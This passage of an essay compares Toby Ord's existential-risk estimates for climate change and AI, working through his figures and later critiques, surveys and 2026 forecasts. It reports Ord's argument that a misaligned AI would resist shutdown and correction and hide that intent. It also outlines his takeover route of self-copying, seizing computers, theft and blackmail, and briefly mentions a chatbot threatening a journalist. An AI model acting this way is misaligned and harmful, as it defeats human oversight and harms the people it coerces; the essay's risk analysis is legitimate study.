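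A remark Ord made to Fitch allows a rough check on the 1 in 1,000. He said we cannot be more than "maybe 99 percent sure" that humanity would survive very severe warming. Suppose the chance of not surviving is exactly 1%, and that all the risk comes from warming of this kind. Ord did not do the following sum, but his two figures imply a 10% chance of such warming:

P(very severe warming) × 1% = 0.1%

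P(very severe warming) = 0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%

Ord did not say how many degrees he meant, though he had just been discussing warming of well over 6 °C and perhaps 10 °C. Because he would allow at most 99% confidence in survival, his figures imply at most a 10% chance of very severe warming. If the chance of not surviving were 2%, they would imply a 5% chance of such warming.

### Why AI came out a hundred times higher

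For AI, Ord did the multiplication himself. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Comparing this with the calculation for climate shows where the hundredfold difference comes from.

| | Chance that the danger arises | Chance that humanity then loses its potential | Result |
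|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 10% (implied) | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI | 50% | 20% | 1 in 10 |

The figure for AI is five times the figure for climate change in the first column and twenty times in the second. Most of the gap between Ord's two estimates therefore comes from what he thought would happen once the danger arrived.

The 50% has some outside support. In a 2016 survey, more than 300 leading machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord took this as evidence that experts found such a machine plausible, not as a forecast of the date, and thought anyone with a very different number should explain why.

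The 20% depends much more on argument. A LessWrong post, *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, reproduces that argument from the book. Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their future because of their greater mental abilities. If people build something that surpasses them, they should expect to lose that control unless they have a good plan for keeping it.

One plan is to give the machine goals that match ours. Ord considered AI that learns by pursuing reward, the leading approach when he was writing. Programmers could write down what earns reward, but human values are too complicated to specify in full. The system could instead learn people's values by watching them, but nobody yet knew how to make that work well enough. Either method would give the system a flawed version of human values. A capable system pursuing the wrong goal would also have reasons to resist being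 switched off or corrected, since both would reduce its reward, and to hide that intention until people could no longer stop it.

Ord described how an AI system could take control of the world without robots. It could copy itself across the internet, take over millions of computers, steal money, and then pay or blackmail people to act for it. Criminals have already done each of these things. Ord called the last step, from having the power of a criminal network to controlling the world, more speculative. Bostrom's 2002 entry assumed that the machine would be powerful enough, so Ord's account fills in much of what was missing.

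Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Bostrom would have classed as shrieks. Ord thought a hostile system might keep humans alive because they would be the most interesting thing it had access to. Neither this estimate nor the one for climate is the chance of extinction alone.

This explains how a catastrophe could happen, but it does not establish that the chance is 20% rather than 2%. Ord's main support for the number was that the people trying to align AI found the problem very hard and were not very hopeful. In the same 2016 survey, half the researchers put at least a 5% chance on the long-run result being "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Using 5% would make Ord's total for AI 2.5%, still 25 times the climate figure. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not consider 2% very different from his own estimate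 of 10%, because a little evidence could move such an uncertain number by a factor of five.

Koehler noticed that Ord's estimates were higher for the dangers with the least precedent. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected, since a long record provides evidence that a disaster is rare. She objected that this reasoning could make people worry about everything they know nothing about. Ord conceded that ignorance alone is not enough reason to worry, and said he would be much less concerned about AI without the comparison with chimpanzees and the argument about machines seeking control.

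The estimates differ a hundredfold mainly because Ord had a worked-out story of how AI could end human control and little evidence against it. For climate, he had a great deal of evidence and had looked for such a story without finding one. Someone who gives little weight to untested arguments could accept everything he wrote about climate and still put the AI risk far lower. Ord thought that starting from a very low number and demanding proof helps scientists avoid false discoveries but is a poor way to estimate a probability. In the book, he called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk he covered, and argued that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

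Ord also considered why anyone would build a machine they believed might ruin the future. He argued that researchers will disagree about the danger, and that those who think it smallest will go ahead. Even someone who put the risk at 10% might accept that risk in return for most of the benefits, and governments may fear that a rival will get there first.

### Climate change as a risk factor

Ord thought climate change mattered more for its effect on other dangers than as a direct threat. He called anything that indirectly raises the chance of an existential catastrophe a risk factor, a term that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) later applied to existing AI systems. He measured a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. He guessed that removing the possibility of war between great powers would cut the total by a tenth, from 1 in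 6 to 1 in 6.7, or by more than a percentage point. Removing climate change would cut it by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, which is one to ten times his estimate of the direct risk.

Ord was thinking mainly of strain on governments. Countries that spend a century quarrelling over who should cut emissions will have less goodwill and attention for other problems. Many of the people now working on climate could otherwise work on those problems.

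He was less convinced by the idea that a hotter world might suffer a second disaster and be unable to cope, because two unlikely events seldom coincide. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely. With Ord's 1 in 10,000 for such a pandemic, the added risk is:

1/20 × 9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

This is less than a twentieth of the direct climate risk. Ord got a larger effect by supposing that ordinary, expected warming strains the world enough to raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. That would add nearly one percentage point for AI alone. The top of his range for climate therefore depends heavily on his estimate for AI. If the AI risk were 2%, the same strain would add only about 0.2 points.

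Ord called these numbers very rough and said hardly anyone had challenged him on them. He also worried that people might persuade themselves that whatever they already wanted to do was the best way to reduce existential risk, since almost any good cause, including better education, reduces it a little.

### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reported that the existential risk from climate change had gone down, for two reasons. The first was that expected emissions were lower. Many of the most alarming forecasts assume RCP8.5, the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases this century. Ord said the world was clearly not on that pathway and was heading somewhere between the two lowest. What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) is slightly less optimistic. It considers RCP4.5, the second-lowest pathway, the most likely outcome of current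 policy, but expects policy to get stricter.

The second reason was climate sensitivity. The likely range had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for about forty years, until the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C. The narrower range made very good outcomes less likely as well as very bad ones, but the top of the range matters most for existential risk. On the old figures, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5 °C. The IPCC now thought there was a 95% chance that it was below 5 °C.

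Ord pointed out that these are different kinds of good news. People made the world safer by lowering their emissions. Scientists also learned that the climate had probably never been as sensitive as they feared, so the risk had been lower all along. Only the first kind shows that efforts to reduce the danger are working. The second is a change in subjective probability, like the calculation that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

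Both changes make very severe warming less likely, but neither does much to change humanity's chance of surviving it. In the earlier calculation, halving the 10% would lower the climate risk to 1 in 2,000, which is still close to 1 in 1,000 for an estimate meant only to get the order of magnitude right. Ord published no new numbers, and said that his old ones were rounded and that none had changed much.

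Ord found it harder to judge whether the risk from AI had risen or fallen. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents trained to win, and his argument about reward applied to them directly. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn a great deal about human values from human writing. Ord thought the remaining problem was to make them care about those values. Language models are also not agents by nature, which weakened his original argument. But he expected people to build agents out of them, and companies since have.

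Ord weighed this against the race between companies. Language models need so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories had come to depend on large corporations, which wanted products quickly. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened a journalist, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and concentrating on larger models. Ord feared that this competition would push companies to take more risks and make it harder for them to stop if a system looked dangerous. He was encouraged that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety in Britain. Overall, he judged the picture for AI to be mixed, with no clear change in the risk.

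## How others have compared climate and AI since

Most later assessments, like Ord's, rank AI as a much greater existential risk than climate change, though few give numerical estimates for both. Researchers have argued most about climate, disagreeing over whether warming could cause civilisation to collapse through famine, war and failing governments at temperatures far below those of a runaway or moist greenhouse.

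### A climate estimate lower than Ord's

John Halstead, a researcher who helped set up a fund for climate charities, wrote a climate report in 2022 for the philosopher William MacAskill's book What We Owe the Future. He estimated future carbon emissions, the warming they would cause and the harm that warming would do. He thought the most likely warming under the policies of the time was 2.7 °C, with about a 5% chance of 4 °C. He put the chance of 6 °C at well below 1%, though it had once looked higher than 10%.

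Halstead also lowered the worst case. Some studies assume that fossil fuels still hold 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon, but he counted only the 1 to 3 trillion that people could recover. It takes about 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon to raise carbon dioxide by 1 ppm. If all 3 trillion tonnes went into the air and stayed there, on top of today's 430 ppm, the total would be:

3,000 ÷ 2.13 + 430 ≈ 1,840 ppm

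The real figure would be lower, because oceans and plants absorb much of what people emit. Even this upper limit is far below 3,000 ppm, the level Goldblatt expected from burning all fossil fuels and the lowest at which Halstead thought a runaway might begin. Halstead expected burning all fossil fuels to warm the planet by about 7 °C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C.

A sudden loss of cloud was among the dangers that worried Halstead most. In some models, clouds change abruptly above 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide and add 8 °C within years or decades, on top of the 5 °C of warming that would already have occurred. Halstead thought that hundreds of millions of people might die, and that the survivors' descendants would live with the heat for thousands of years. But he found it hard to construct a plausible path to 1,200 ppm.

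He built several models of extinction caused directly by climate change and struggled to get the risk over all time above 1 in 100,000. For indirect harm, he considered a chain in which warming damages harvests, hunger leads to civil wars, and those wars draw in other countries. His best guess for the risk of an existential catastrophe by indirect routes was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

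Models of known dangers leave out the unknown ones, which account for most of Ord's 1 in 1,000. Bostrom's rule about flawed analyses shows how much that could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that Halstead's analysis is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The added risk is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

That is ten times his best guess. Ord and Halstead could therefore agree on everything scientists know about the climate and still give very different estimates.

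For AI, Halstead cited a 2017 survey of hundreds of AI researchers, whose median answers implied about a 4% chance of extinction by the end of the century. This is 40 times the highest figure he could reach for indirect climate risk, and 4,000 times his best guess. The comparison is loose because he compared his own model with an opinion poll.

Halstead recommended working on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war ahead of climate change, largely because so few people work on them. He estimated that society spends about $1 trillion a year on climate change, including $10 billion from philanthropists. His argument is about where one more person or dollar would help most, so it could hold even if climate change and AI were equally dangerous.

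### Catastrophe without a runaway

Two weeks before Halstead's report came out, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of collapse or extinction through climate change "dangerously underexplored" in *Climate Endgame*. They gave no probability for either. They complained that researchers concentrate on warming of 1.5 to 2 °C, when the world was heading for 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100, and seldom study how one kind of damage might set off another.

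They pointed out that climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could also provoke wars, help diseases spread, or strain so many systems at once that they fail together, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It could also leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war, though Ord had thought this last route was minor.

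About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, Kemp and colleagues project about 2 billion by 2070, many of them in countries whose governments are already unstable. They also cite a study of the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, which found that the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year rises from 7% with 2 °C of warming to 86% with 4 °C.

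Halstead cited studies projecting that people would on average eat more than today even with 4 °C of warming, because farming will keep improving. Both findings could be right, since average harvests can rise over a century that also has very bad years. Kemp and colleagues were worried about those years, when governments might ban food exports and make shortages worse elsewhere.

Their figure of an 18% chance that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C is hard to accept. The IPCC's assessment, as Ord described it, gives only a 5% chance that it is above 5 °C. Together, these figures would put 13% of the probability between 4.5 and 5 °C, which seems far too much for such a narrow band when the likely range ends at 4 °C.

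The two sides also mean different things by disaster. Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of vital systems such as food. Humanity might recover from such a catastrophe, in which case it would not be existential in Bostrom's sense. They reject his definition as a basis for research because it depends on what people think the future ought to hold. Halstead could therefore be right that extinction is extremely unlikely, and Kemp and colleagues could also be right to worry about catastrophe as they define it.

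### Whether small chances of disaster add up

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but denied that scientists neglect it. About half the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to the most extreme pathway, which many researchers now consider implausible. They also considered the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people implausible, because it assumes a world in 2100 that runs largely on coal and has no climate policy. In their view, a more plausible high scenario gives 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming and costs the world 2 to 15% of its economic output in 2100.

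In their answer, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, conceded that such high emissions look unlikely. They argued that temperatures could still get that high if the climate responds more strongly than expected, or if emissions continue for longer. They also accused their critics of confusing catastrophe with extreme warming. Disaster could arise at any of five stages: emissions, the climate's response, the resulting damage, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. If each stage has a 99% chance of passing without catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is:

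1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The 99% is an assumption, and the result depends entirely on it. At 99.9% for each stage, the answer would be 0.5%. The sum also assumes that failure at any one stage is enough. If a catastrophe required all five to go wrong, and they were independent, the chance would be:

0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

Some stages have to fail together to cause a catastrophe, because high emissions do little harm if the climate barely responds to them. But they need not all fail, because a fragile society might collapse after modest warming. Most of the dispute between Halstead and Kemp's group is about where the truth lies between one failure being enough and every stage having to fail, and nobody has measured this.

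The critics also worried about the effects of the research. Burgess and colleagues noted that false alarms about overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga feared that people would come to see climate change as unsolvable and give up. Kemp and colleagues replied to Burgess's group that models of nuclear winter had strengthened campaigns for disarmament, and they proposed public deliberation as a safeguard against dictatorial responses.

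### Slow disasters and Bostrom's categories

Kemp has also criticised the study of existential risk in *Democratising Risk*, a paper written with Carla Zoe Cremer. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), they argue that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and that most people alive would probably not share that idea. They also warn that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. The philosopher Émile Torres is among those who object that attention to extinction and to hypothetical future people can divert concern from catastrophes people are already suffering.

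Early work on global catastrophes listed hazards one at a time, such as an asteroid, a virus or a machine. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a 2024 paper he wrote with Kemp and others, which argues that this approach neglects how vulnerable societies are and how they can amplify a shock. The same asteroid or drought does more damage to a world with fragile supply chains. A list like Bostrom's would therefore underrate a danger like climate change, because a list of single hazards has no obvious place for a collapse with several modest causes, and his bangs also have to be relatively sudden.

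Bostrom's definition of existential risk is a partial reply, because it sets no limit on how long a catastrophe may take. His categories of crunches and whimpers covered the slower ones, even if he gave them less attention, and Ord counted any collapse that becomes unavoidable within the century. A slow disaster must still be permanent to qualify, and on this point the evidence favours Bostrom and Ord. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes the interaction of dangers seriously but still calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several dangers combined.

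The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risk, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review describes how AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without taking control, by making wars more destructive or more likely to escalate, or by advancing dangerous work in fields such as biology faster than governments can respond.

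A fairer treatment of slow disasters would therefore raise the estimates for both climate change and AI, but it would not necessarily narrow the gap between them. Halstead argued that we should expect the most dangerous technologies to have the largest indirect effects too, and gave biotechnology as his example. This is only a rule of thumb, and climate change could be an exception because it puts pressure on every country at once.

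### What surveys and forecasters say

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as other dangers to whole societies, "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not mention climate change. Pandemics and nuclear war were given only as examples, so the signatories did not say that climate change matters less, but the choice of examples matches Halstead's list of more pressing problems.

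ÓhÉigeartaigh does not rank the risks himself. He describes extinction or collapse from climate change as a matter of academic debate, and loss of control over a superhuman AI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. He also cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

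A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. The paper suggests that their unfamiliarity with the research partly explains this. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry could instead explain their knowledge.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered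 pathogens at 0.01%. Ord's figure for AI is about 26 times as high, although it also covers futures in which people survive without control.

The tournament had no separate question about extinction from climate change. Its climate questions were about temperatures and clean technology, so it provides no direct comparison with AI. Subtracting the named risks from the total would not give a climate figure either, because the medians for separate questions need not sum to the median for the total.

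Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (one in so many) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The tournament's participants were more used to thinking about probability, and one of the institute's employees expected the format to affect them less, but nobody had tested this.

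Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the predictions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
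| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

AI improved faster than both groups expected, and two technologies for limiting climate change improved more slowly than they expected. Both results are, if anything, bad news. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy so far and beliefs about existential risk, so the short-term results don't help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

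### AI forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts for AI have changed much more than those for climate. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress, moved its dates earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them only slightly earlier again. (This is Brendan Halstead, not the John Halstead of the climate report.) Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

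Three months earlier, under even the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

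These dates mainly affect the first of the two numbers that Ord multiplied, his 50% chance of superhuman AI within a century. Raising it to 100% would only double his estimate:

100% × 20% = 1 in 5

The second number, the 20% chance of then losing control, matters at least as much. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give such a system the right goals, and they want an industry-wide pause. If they are right, 20% may be too low, but evidence about the speed of research cannot show whether it is.

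On the same day in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They too expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

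In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Delays like this would give governments time to adapt to AI that people use within existing rules, but they offer less protection against the system in Ord's scenario, which steals money and takes over computers without anyone's approval. For risks that better-designed AI cannot remove, Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. Kemp and colleagues had argued for studying societies' resilience to climate change, where the damage also depends on how fragile a society is when the shock arrives.
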